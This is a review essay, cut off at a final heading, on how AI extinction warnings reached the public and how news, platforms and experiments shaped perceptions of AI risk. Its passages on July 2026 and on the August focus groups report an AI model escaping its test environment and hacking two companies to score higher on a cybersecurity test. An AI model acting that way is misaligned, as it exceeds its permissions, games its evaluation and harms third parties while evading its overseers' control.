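The first warnings to reach a mass audience came from a few famous people. In May 2014 Stephen Hawking published a newspaper article, prompted by the film *Transcendence*, with three co-authors. According to the University of Nottingham, they included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, and the physicist Max Tegmark. In August the entrepreneur Elon Musk tweeted that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that developing it was like "summoning the demon", and suggested that governments might need to oversee it. In December Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race. By then the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had published *Superintelligence*, a book about how machines far more capable than people might escape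 control. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) described the media as "buzzing" with the idea.

From 2023 onwards, most of the prominent warnings were joint ones:

| Date | Text | Some of its backers | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group | Musk, Russell, Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
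| May 2023 | One-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit | Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind | That the world treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, like pandemics and nuclear war |
| October 2025 | Statement from the Future of Life Institute | Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, the musician will.i.am, the actor Stephen Fry, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
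| July 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier", a petition | More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei | US support for an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development |
| September 2026 | "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay by Amodei | Altman and Musk, who publicly agreed | A slower pace of improvement in AI models |

Hinton's and Bengio's warnings carry special weight because the two helped invent the methods behind today's AI. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for that work. The third winner, Yann LeCun, disagreed with them and called the talk of doom "preposterously ridiculous" in an article that The Living Library reposted. Leading researchers were divided, so reporters who quoted both sides were not creating the false balance of the MMR coverage.

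The pause letter did not produce a pause, and Musk incorporated his own AI company, xAI, in the same month that he signed it. In September 2026, by contrast, the companies' own leaders asked to slow down. Brewster (2026) reported in *'Dario is right'* that on September 12 Amodei published his essay, Altman agreed, and Musk added only "Dario is right". The four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Four days later, ABC News reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) that the wider industry was divided.

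### Alarm without a disaster

Public alarm about a technology usually follows an event, such as the reactor meltdown at Three Mile Island or the discovery of the pesticide EDB in food in Florida. British shoppers turned against GM food without a GM accident, but they had recently lived through BSE. In *The role of experts in the public perception of risk*, Neri and Cozman (2020) looked for a comparable trigger for AI. They applied the social amplification framework to Twitter data from 2007 to 2018 to examine when and how people began to associate AI with risk.

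The study found that public perceptions of AI risk were mostly about existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term prospects. This idea became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014, which the study traced to public statements by experts. It also found that actual disasters had not changed perceptions of AI risk in the period it covered.

Accidents involving automated systems had already happened. In May 2010 automated trading helped cause a plunge in American share prices that reversed within the hour, and in August 2012 faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million. Neri and Cozman cite reports on both events. Few people seem to have taken either one as a sign of what AI might do. In the framework's terms, the accidents had little signal value, perhaps because reporters described them as computer glitches in a remote industry. Musk's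 demon metaphor, by contrast, gave people a picture of the danger and named AI as its cause.

The statements also had secondary impacts. Neri and Cozman mention a White House policy initiative and point out that such impacts can be good or neutral, since in this case people founded new institutes and companies. One example is OpenAI, which Altman, Musk and others started in December 2015 with the stated aim of developing AI safely. Its products now prompt new warnings about AI.

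The study supports its conclusion about timing better than its conclusion about causes. Musk, Hawking and Bostrom all spoke or published within a few months of one another, so Twitter data can hardly separate their effects. Neri and Cozman accept that they would need a network analysis, which follows messages from user to user, to show how the idea spread. Twitter users also don't represent the general public, and existential risk dominated only their discussion of AI risk, not of AI as a whole. *Tweeting AI* (2018) found that posts about AI were more positive than Twitter posts overall, and that lay users were more positive than experts. The warnings of 2014 therefore settled what people meant by AI risk without making most Twitter users pessimistic about AI.

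Even so, AI differs from nuclear power because people can ask what broke and who was hurt after a nuclear accident, but can only ask who made a prediction about AI and why. Kasperson and colleagues' framework covers such predictions because it counts reports as risk events. But when a risk is known only from people's warnings, any reason to doubt those people is also a reason to doubt the risk.

That began to change in July 2026, when an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked two companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It did so to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman said that this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that OpenAI had paused its own training. He did not sign the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, but The Standard's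 *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn* reports that he argued in an interview published the same day that developers might have to slow down voluntarily. Unlike the 2014 warnings, the leaders' calls to slow down in 2026 followed an incident, as one would expect from the framework.

### Why people believe a warning

Psychologists have studied what makes a source persuasive mostly with subjects other than AI. In a 1951 experiment by Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss, students read identical articles attributed to different sources. An article on whether atomic submarines were practical, for example, was attributed either to J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across four topics, a net 23 percent of readers moved towards the article's view when they thought the source trustworthy,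 compared with 7 percent when they did not. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared. The students seem to have remembered the arguments better than their sources, so a respected name may make a warning more persuasive only temporarily.

The Hovland experiment concerned a physicist speaking about physics, but Hawking's expertise was in cosmology and Musk's was in running companies. In the talk *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos describes both as prestigious figures who popularised doomsday scenarios and influenced policy debate between 2014 and 2018, despite having little or no knowledge of AI programming. Krakovna (2015), an AI researcher and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, also objected to the attention such figures received, but because she thought the media's relentless focus on Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates hid the AI researchers who shared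 their concern. She pointed readers to a review by the blogger Scott Alexander, who had profiled only respected industry scientists and full professors at good schools with highly cited papers.

Both complaints are fair, but Krakovna's limits how far Galanos's applies. Russell co-wrote Hawking's first article, so the message did not come only from outsiders, even if the headlines named only outsiders. In this case, fame distorted the public's idea of who was worried more than its idea of what they were worried about.

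Listeners who know little about a subject should depend most on the speaker, and a survey at Harvard University fits that expectation. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how 89 people answered the same questions before and after a March 2026 event with a talk, a two-sided conversation and a question session. The event was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for halting the development of superintelligence. Respondents' median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. Among those with little prior familiarity, 60 percent raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while 20 percent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

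The audience had chosen to come and was already worried, there was no comparison group, and the second survey came immediately after the event, when the speakers' influence would be strongest. The contrast between newcomers and experts is still informative because both groups heard the same speakers. Newcomers may have deferred to the speakers, or the arguments may just have been new to them.

In 1983, Richard Petty, John Cacioppo and David Schumann showed students advertisements for a fictitious razor, endorsed by either sports stars or ordinary citizens. The endorser's fame influenced students who had little personal stake in the product, while those who expected to choose a razor for themselves paid attention to the quality of the arguments instead. If the result carries over to AI, celebrities should have the most effect on people who think the issue does not concern them.

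The best case for including celebrities among the signatories of the October 2025 superintelligence statement may be that they reached new audiences. Prince Harry has no expertise on whether superintelligence can be controlled, but his name put a technical proposal into newspapers whose readers would not have heard of Bengio. Bannon and will.i.am speak to audiences who may have little else in common, which also made the proposal harder to dismiss as partisan. However, nobody has measured what these signatories added, and as with Jenny McCarthy's campaign against vaccines, the publicity is easier to document than its effect.

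People also give extra weight to testimony against the speaker's own interest. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested this in 1966 by having schoolchildren read arguments about the powers of courts and prosecutors. A convicted criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, but he was at least as persuasive as a prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones.

Several warnings about AI have come from researchers who gave up a salary to issue them, which makes a commercial motive hard to find. Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives" (Huamani, 2026). One of his former colleagues, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), stayed but agreed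 that AI could kill humanity. Company heads have not given up their jobs, and their motives are more contested.

### The argument that warnings are advertising

An executive who calls a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) adds that if AI is dangerous, people may conclude that only a few companies can build it safely, a message that helps those companies raise money. Philstar (2026) reported that after Anthropic suggested a coordinated global pause in June 2026, others in the industry and White House officials said its focus on worst cases overstated the risks and amounted to a strategy for slowing rivals.

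AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* gives the fullest account of how the industry benefits from such warnings. The organisation, which campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, says that some industries respond to evidence of harm by asking for more research, while AI executives draw attention to potential future threats, relying more on the images of *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* than on facts. It adds that even the nuclear industry always minimised its risks. Grba's *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025) traces bold predictions about AI back to the field's early days and attributes them partly to vague theory and partly to the temptation to exploit economic and political turmoil.

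The nuclear comparison can also be used against AlgorithmWatch's conclusion. If talk of catastrophe sold products, some reactor builder would probably have found that out. Metropolitan Edison played down the danger at Three Mile Island because frightened neighbours were bad for business, and frightened consumers are bad for AI companies too. The same Axios article calls the message "a scary pitch to consumers" and cites an NBC News poll in which only 26 percent of American voters viewed AI positively. But AI companies also speak to investors, who may take a warning that alarms voters as a sign that the technology will be enormously powerful and worth owning a share of. A young company that depends on their money may accept alarming the public to get it.

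Some of the warnings also do not fit the simple explanation that they advertise the speaker's products. Hawking had no AI product to sell. In February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He cannot have been advertising OpenAI's models, although he may have been building interest in a future company.

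A better test is whether company leaders accept setbacks to their business that fit their warnings, and the record is mixed. Dawn (2026) reports that Anthropic barred the US military from using its models to spy on people at home or to run weapons without human control, and that the government put the company on a national security blacklist in response. Dawn also notes that Anthropic kept releasing increasingly powerful models. The September calls to slow down are hard to explain as a trick to hold back rivals, because the main rivals also agreed to slow down. The four companies may still share a commercial interest, since a slower race would save them all some money.

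Companies also have information that outsiders lack. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) acknowledges that critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing" when companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development. But the labs work with new models weeks before the public sees them and have early training data on future models months in advance, so they may be warning about progress that nobody else can see yet. This makes their warnings more valuable but also harder to check.

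The marketing argument therefore reasonably explains why companies tolerate, and sometimes repeat, warnings that other industries would suppress. But it is a poor reason to think the warnings are false, because the danger does not depend on a chief executive's motives, and an executive can believe that AI is dangerous and also benefit from saying so.

### Whether the public trusts AI leaders

Two American polls from September 2026 asked about the people giving these warnings, and their results appear at first to disagree. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports on one of them, an online survey of 2,064 adults that Public First ran for Politico from September 13 to 15, just after the leaders' calls to slow down. About half thought that AI leaders who warned that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believed it, while 26 percent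 thought they were marketing their products as more powerful or important.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, asked how much people trusted the leaders of AI companies:

| Trust in leaders of AI companies | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| A lot | 3% |
| Some | 21% |
| Not so much | 29% |
| None at all | 45% |

The two results are compatible because sincerity is only one part of trust. Someone may distrust Altman precisely because they think he means what he says about extinction and continues to build the technology anyway. Coxon's accusation depends on that combination. The questions also differed, since Politico's pollsters asked about one kind of statement and Quinnipiac's asked about the leaders in general, so Quinnipiac's respondents could have been thinking of jobs, privacy or electricity bills.

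Distrust of the leaders evidently does not make people dismiss the danger. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, so at least 47 percent of adults both had this concern and distrusted the leaders. Distrust may itself be a reason for concern, since people who distrust those in charge of a technology may feel that they have no control over it, and Slovic linked lack of control to dread.

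Other surveys suggest that the problem extends beyond a few chief executives. In a 2026 Bentley University and Gallup poll reported by Semafor, 27 percent of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked American adults who should make decisions about developing advanced AI, international bodies were among their top choices. The institute campaigns for restrictions on AI, so its choice of questions deserves some caution.

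### Tests that change the messenger

Polls measure what people think of AI leaders, but not whether a warning persuades more people when it comes from a scientist than from an actor, an executive or a bishop. To test that, researchers would have to give randomly chosen groups the same text attributed to different sources, as Hovland and Weiss did. Researchers have run few such experiments on AI risk, and none of the recent studies described here does exactly that.

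In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), researchers randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four passages. There was one each by Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a WIRED article that did not mention existential risk. Russell summarised the problem of aligning AI, Joy wrote mostly about other technologies, and Aschenbrenner told a vivid story about the near future, so any difference between the groups could come from the argument, the style or the author's reputation.

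A warning may change how people see AI even without a famous author. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), researchers questioned people before and after they read passages that described AI in more or less human terms. The more human wording had little or no immediate effect on readers' perceptions, but a passage about the dangers of AI changed them substantially.

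The most direct evidence about company leaders comes from focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on sessions in which American conservatives and liberals turned a dial to show their reactions while listening to a message. In late July the message argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run AI companies, were worried. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Musk's prominence on the American right was apparently not enough to win conservatives over, but the message named all three men together, so his effect can't be separated from that of the other two.

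In August, Engagious replaced the three names with a plain account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Risks that earlier groups had considered speculative now seemed plausible to both conservatives and liberals. Some participants mentioned *2001* and *The Terminator*, but they did not dismiss the danger.

Engagious did not assign people to the scripts at random, and it changed other things between the rounds. The August script acknowledged that AI risk sounded like Hollywood, and it replaced a weak argument that AI makes people dumber with a stronger one that it dehumanises them. The incident may therefore have had less effect than Engagious claims. The firm had also expected that discussing present harms first would be enough to make catastrophic risks believable, and was surprised that its audiences wanted an example of something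 that had already gone wrong.

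## Which AI risks the news and online platforms select

Most people who know of Hinton's or Amodei's warnings encountered them in a news story or video clip that an editor or a ranking algorithm had picked from a much larger supply of material about AI. Newsrooms and platforms are therefore amplification stations, and they influence public perception partly by what they leave out. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* discusses a complaint from some people in the technology industry that journalists are obsessed with killer robots. Researchers have tested this complaint by counting the harms mentioned in thousands of articles and videos.

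### How much coverage concerns harm

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers 42,853 English-language articles about AI that news outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. A language model classified 16,312 of them, or 38 percent, as reporting a harm that had happened or that people feared.

That share does not seem to have grown since. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, searches the world's news for AI incidents, in which a system caused harm, and hazards, in which it might have. Its monitor had listed about 19,500 incidents and hazards by December 2026. The number of incidents in the news is rising, but the OECD says their share of all AI news has fallen. A conference talk on the same monitor, *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), describes the share as stable. The monitor also counts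 some predictions, such as Leopold Aschenbrenner's warning, in an entry from December 1, 2026, that advanced AI could make asset prices collapse worldwide.

Journalists' choice of sources may help explain why so many articles mention no harm. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* found that nearly 60 percent of British articles about AI in 2018 concerned the industry's products, announcements and initiatives. A third relied on industry sources, six times as many as relied on government. Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating mainstream reporting on artificial intelligence* found that 67 percent of the people the New York Times quoted on AI worked in the commercial technology industry. The newspaper tended to present experts from outside the industry as sceptics, whatever they were arguing.

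*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analysed 208 articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, published in the year before ChatGPT's release. The tone was generally cautious, but it was more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were its developers or vendors. The sources may not have caused the difference, because a story about a product launch is likely both to be positive and to quote the company.

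Reliance on industry sources does not attenuate every risk, since some company leaders themselves warn of extinction. But journalists gave little space in 2025 to Amodei, the most persistent of them. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026), an analysis of 12,000 articles by the media-monitoring firm Carma, found that Altman received 33 percent of the coverage of AI leaders, Musk 27 percent and Amodei 4 percent. Those figures predate Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026.

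### The harms that journalists choose

Allaham and colleagues sorted the harms in their 16,312 articles into categories. An article could belong to more than one.

| Category | Examples | Share of articles that mention a harm |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, election disinformation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance, damage to mental health | 14.2% |
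| Content safety | Child abuse material, sexual deepfakes | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control over AI | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Carbon emissions, water use | 1.9% |

Existential risk thus appeared in about 1,180 articles, fewer than 3 percent of all the articles about AI. Economic harms appeared in more than three times as many. On this evidence, catastrophe did not dominate the news, although Neri and Cozman found that it dominated discussion of AI risk on Twitter up to 2018.

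The exact percentages are less reliable than the ranking. The language model that assigned the categories scored 0.60 against human coders on a measure where 1 is perfect, and the researchers dropped six other categories that it classified poorly. They also couldn't retrieve most of the articles they wanted, often because of paywalls. An average over almost three years could hide a burst of alarm, such as the one around the extinction statement of May 2023.

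A list of the harms that articles report also misses their imagery. *Less hype, more drama*, a University of Manchester study, found that three newspapers commonly compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change. An article can make such a comparison in passing without reporting any existential harm, but Kasperson and colleagues suspected that symbols are the most powerful part of a risk signal. Images of catastrophe could therefore influence readers more than the share of coverage about catastrophic harm suggests.

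### Differences between countries and political camps

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, compared 12,385 articles about AI harms from six countries. It sorted the harms into seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier classifications of risk. In the United States and South Africa, the most common category was socioeconomic and environmental harm, which includes inequality and lost jobs. This category appeared in 45 percent of the South African articles and 25 percent of the Israeli ones. In Britain, Australia, India and Israel, journalists wrote most often about malicious uses such as disinformation and cyberattacks.

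The category that includes extinction appeared in 20 percent of the American articles. This is consistent with the 7 percent in the global study, because the category also covers ordinary failures, such as a chatbot whose safeguards are easy to break.

The researchers compared US outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. The table shows the two ends of the scale.

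| Category of harm | Left-biased outlets | Right-biased outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Malicious use | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Right-biased outlets wrote more about discrimination than left-biased outlets did, but the two groups covered different kinds. Right-biased outlets reported that chatbots were skewed against conservatives and that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-biased outlets reported that mortgage algorithms discriminated against applicants of colour and that police had wrongly arrested a pregnant woman, Porcha Woodruff, after a faulty facial-recognition match. A pollster who found that both audiences worried about biased AI could easily mistake this for agreement.

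In the global study, right-biased outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1 percent of their articles about harm, compared with 6.8 percent for left-biased outlets. In the American sample, right-biased outlets wrote about extinction and loss of control, while left-biased outlets wrote about weak safeguards. The American comparison is rough because right-biased outlets supplied only about 460 of the 7,893 articles.

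### What readers take from the news

These counts describe what readers could have seen, not what they read, remembered or believed. They are also a poor guide to how often harm occurs because, according to a view cited in TIME, news reports capture only a fraction of the AI harms people experience. Nor can the counts establish whether journalists shaped public opinion or followed it. British editors attacked GM food in 1999 partly because their readers already disliked it. Researchers could connect coverage of the MMR controversy to what people believed because they surveyed the public in the same year. Experiments that show people a headline can test its effect more directly.

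Kim and Jung (2025), in *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk*, used the social amplification framework to compare South Korean news articles about generative AI with readers' comments. They collected 56,468 articles published between January 2023 and June 2024 on Naver, the country's largest news portal, and 68,393 comments. They took up to ten comments per article, choosing those with the most likes after subtracting dislikes.

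A computer model then grouped sentences from the articles, and whole comments, by meaning. The largest news topic was how companies were adopting AI. Other topics in the top six covered the chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix, company profits and stock investment. Kim and Jung describe the comments as more negative than the articles, with complaints about short selling (betting that a share price will fall), losses on cryptocurrency, fake news and the regulation of games. One commenter thought of *The Terminator* and expected machines to keep people as servants.

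The contrast between the news and the comments is smaller than that description suggests. The three largest comment topics were short selling, smartphones and technology companies, so readers were often discussing the same businesses as the journalists. Kim and Jung also inferred the comments' negative tone from the topics rather than scoring each comment. The six largest news topics contained only about 12 percent of the sentences, so the comparison leaves out most of the coverage.

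Kim and Jung took 22 risks of generative AI from earlier research. They converted the definition of each risk and the text of each topic into a vector, a list of numbers that represents meaning, and calculated the cosine similarity between each risk and each topic. Texts with closely related meanings score near 1, and unrelated texts score near 0. The table gives the scores of the five highest-scoring risks for articles and for comments, beside the five risks that the Korean government's AI guidelines stress most. A dash means a risk was outside the top five.

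| Risk | Score in articles | Score in comments | Rank in government guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 0.576 | – | – |
| Misuse, such as plagiarism | 0.558 | 0.507 | – |
| Industry disruption | 0.518 | 0.506 | – |
| Governance | 0.510 | 0.492 | – |
| False output | 0.508 | – | 2 |
| Job losses | – | 0.483 | – |
| Leaks of sensitive information | – | 0.482 | 1 |
| Privacy | – | – | 3 |
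| Intellectual property | – | – | 4 |
| Bias | – | – | 5 |

Kim and Jung conclude that journalists amplified some risks, but that this amplification stayed largely within particular stations, because commenters did not always take up the same risks. Job losses were among the top five risks only for commenters. Kim and Jung expect public debate to concentrate on changes in industry and work rather than on AI ethics or global regulation.

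The topics support this conclusion better than the similarity scores do. Three of the five risks are the same in both lists, and the first and fifth scores in the comments differ by only 0.025. Kim and Jung treat scores below 0.5 as not meaningful, which excludes three of the five comment scores, including the one for job losses. The scores also measure subject matter, not alarm, so an article about a new product that solves a security problem could score as high on cybersecurity as one about a breach. Extinction was not among the 22 risks, so the study cannot show how much Koreans read or wrote about it.

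Naver is a reasonable place to study Korean news, since 69 percent of Koreans reach news through search engines and aggregators, more than twice the average across 46 countries. Its commenters represent the public less well. The sample averages about 1.2 comments per article, so many articles must have had none, and most of the comments came from popular articles. Kim and Jung also chose the best-liked comments, which favors opinions that were already popular with other users.

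### How ranking by engagement works

Platforms apply the same kind of selection to nearly everything their users see. A service such as YouTube or TikTok estimates how likely a user is to watch, like, share or comment on each available video, based on what that user and similar users did before. It combines the estimates into a score and shows the highest-scoring videos first. The service then uses the user's reactions to make its next estimates, and creators see which of their videos did well and make more like them.

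As an amplification station, a ranking system differs from a newspaper editor in two ways. An editor chooses one set of stories for all readers, while the system chooses separately for each user, so it can amplify AI risk for one person and attenuate it for another. The system also responds to engagement regardless of motive, so an angry comment may raise a video's ranking as much as an admiring one.

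Schwarz and Unselt (2024), in *Rage against the machine?*, studied popular YouTube videos about AI from 2018, when public interest in AI briefly peaked. They assessed how much of a threat to society each video described and how far it suggested that society could cope. Most videos either balanced threat and coping or described no threat, and the tone was mainly positive or neutral. But according to Kim and Jung's summary, among the 501 videos, those that emphasised the threat more were more likely to attract views and comments.

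Creators therefore made mostly reassuring videos, but the frightening ones drew more of a response. One would expect this pattern if engagement ranking amplified the risk, but it does not prove that the ranking did so. The alarming videos may have had more famous speakers or come from larger channels, and YouTube's recommendations helped produce the view counts. The sample also included only much-viewed videos, so it excludes frightening ones that few people watched.

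Catastrophe was also a minor theme in later evidence from online video. Free Systems' *Memes > Doom*, an analysis published in a newsletter, covers about 25,000 TikTok and YouTube videos from 2026 with more than two billion views. Videos that embraced AI outnumbered those that opposed it by about three to one. Of the views that opposing videos received, 22 percent went to those about the theft of artists' work, 19 percent to deepfakes and misinformation, 13 percent to job losses, 8 percent to existential risk and 6 percent to data centres. Existential risk had a similar share of news articles about harm, at 7 percent, though the two counts used different definitions. Many of the most popular videos on existential risk showed Hinton or summarised what well-known AI figures think.

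The three-to-one ratio reflects what creators make more than public opinion. The largest group of videos classed as embracing AI, at 43 percent, was memes and visual effects such as dancing pandas. One reader commented on the article that people may watch such videos because they dislike them, or scroll past them.

Platforms can also attenuate the perception of risk. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21,773 items about language models and health from news outlets, research press releases, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit. The items were generally positive and became more so between late 2022 and the end of 2024. TikTok and Reddit users discussed wellbeing and mental health more than professional writers did, but paid little attention to the risks.

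Users who seek out discussion of AI's dangers often write about their own lives. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) analysed posts from two Reddit forums, one about AI dangers and one about chatbot addiction. Addiction and dependence on chatbots were the main theme of 15 percent of posts, compared with 12 percent for existential risk and AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. These proportions reflect which forums the researchers chose. Fear was concentrated in posts about control, autonomy and technical risk, which fits Slovic's link between dread and lack of control.

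People outside the platform companies cannot easily separate what audiences want from what the ranking gives them. *Fear Doesn't Go Viral, It Lingers* (2026) examined TikTok videos that made people afraid of food. Its data showed when comments arrived, but not when or to whom TikTok had shown a video. If an old video attracted new comments, it was therefore impossible to tell whether viewers had returned to it or TikTok had shown it to new people.

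## Experiments on how people respond to messages about AI catastrophe

Counts of articles and videos show what people could have encountered about AI, but not how it affected them. To measure the effect, researchers give people a message about AI risk and then ask for their views. Most of these experiments bear on two complaints about warnings of catastrophe. Some critics say the warnings crowd out concern about the harms AI already causes, and some campaigners say the warnings make people turn away from the subject.

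### The distraction hypothesis

The distraction hypothesis holds that talk of AI catastrophe draws concern away from the harms AI does now, such as biased decisions and deepfakes. Its best-known statement is Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, published in June 2023, weeks after company leaders had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. The editors argued that the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build it, which brings investment to technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them. They also argued that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

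The philosopher Huw Price wrote the fullest reply, *Big bang, low bar* (2024), which grew out of Price and Connelly's *Nature and the Machines* (2023). Price applies a rule from safety engineering that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure in the space shuttle, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100, and in 1986 Challenger exploded and killed its crew of seven. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident for every 10 million flights, which Price treats as a crude upper limit on the risk anyone should accept from a technology that could kill everyone. People who want to set the danger aside therefore need far stronger evidence than people who want to study it, though Price does not argue that AI will end humanity. He also sees no need to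 choose between present and future harms, because regulators have to deal with both together.

Price's rule is a good reason to take the risk of extinction seriously, but Nature's editors could accept the rule and still object if time spent on extinction reduced the time spent on biased algorithms. Experiments can test whether people make that trade.

### What catastrophe headlines changed

The most direct test comes from the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with a total of 10,800 participants, 1,500 British and the rest American. They preregistered their hypotheses before collecting any data.

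Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and the fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be if they happened.

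The table shows how much the catastrophe headlines changed the ratings. An asterisk marks a result that remained statistically significant after correcting for the 69 hypotheses the researchers had registered. Without the correction, three or four would look significant by chance at the usual threshold.

| What participants rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
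| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines about catastrophe made catastrophe seem more possible, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Negative figures in the last four rows would suggest that the headlines also distracted people from present harms. The only negative figure is the drop of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. The drop disappeared in June, when the sample was larger and everyone rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. In February, the catastrophe headlines made AI seem more capable of causing present harms. Participants considered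 present harms more likely than catastrophe, whatever they had read.

*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a statistical analysis of survey answers, supports the same conclusion. People who feared that AI might become uncontrollable were also more worried about misinformation and weak regulation. This is much weaker evidence than the experiments, because some people may worry about everything.

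The experiments suggest that reading about extinction does not make people think bias or deepfakes matter less. Concern about extinction could still take some of the time they would have given to those problems. Ratings cannot rule this out, because a participant can rate every risk as serious, while a person with limited time has to choose among them. Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank the risks and offered them a petition to sign, but they based their conclusion on the ratings.

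### Attention in governments and companies

The complaint in Nature was largely about governments and companies, so surveys of the public can't settle it. Legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited money. Some writers accept that a trade-off exists and use it to argue for putting catastrophe second. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* welcomes policymakers' move away from existential risk at the 2025 Paris summit, arguing that resources are limited and other risks are more urgent.

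In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) split the claim that warnings of AI catastrophe distract institutions from present harms into four effects: more hype and investment, more influence for technology executives, companies steering debate towards the future, and politicians writing laws about the future. They found little support for any of them. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that better than warnings do. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy debates, but they played risks down. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

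These examples show that present harms still received attention, but not that they received as much as they would have without the warnings. Britain's 2023 summit on AI safety did emphasise existential risk, which Swoboda and colleagues consider natural for an international meeting. They also concede that some measures compete. For instance, cleaning biased or toxic material out of training data may do nothing to prevent a loss of control. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. The institutional claim is unproven and will be hard to prove, because nobody can observe what institutions would have done in 2023 without the extinction statement.

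### Reading about doomsday
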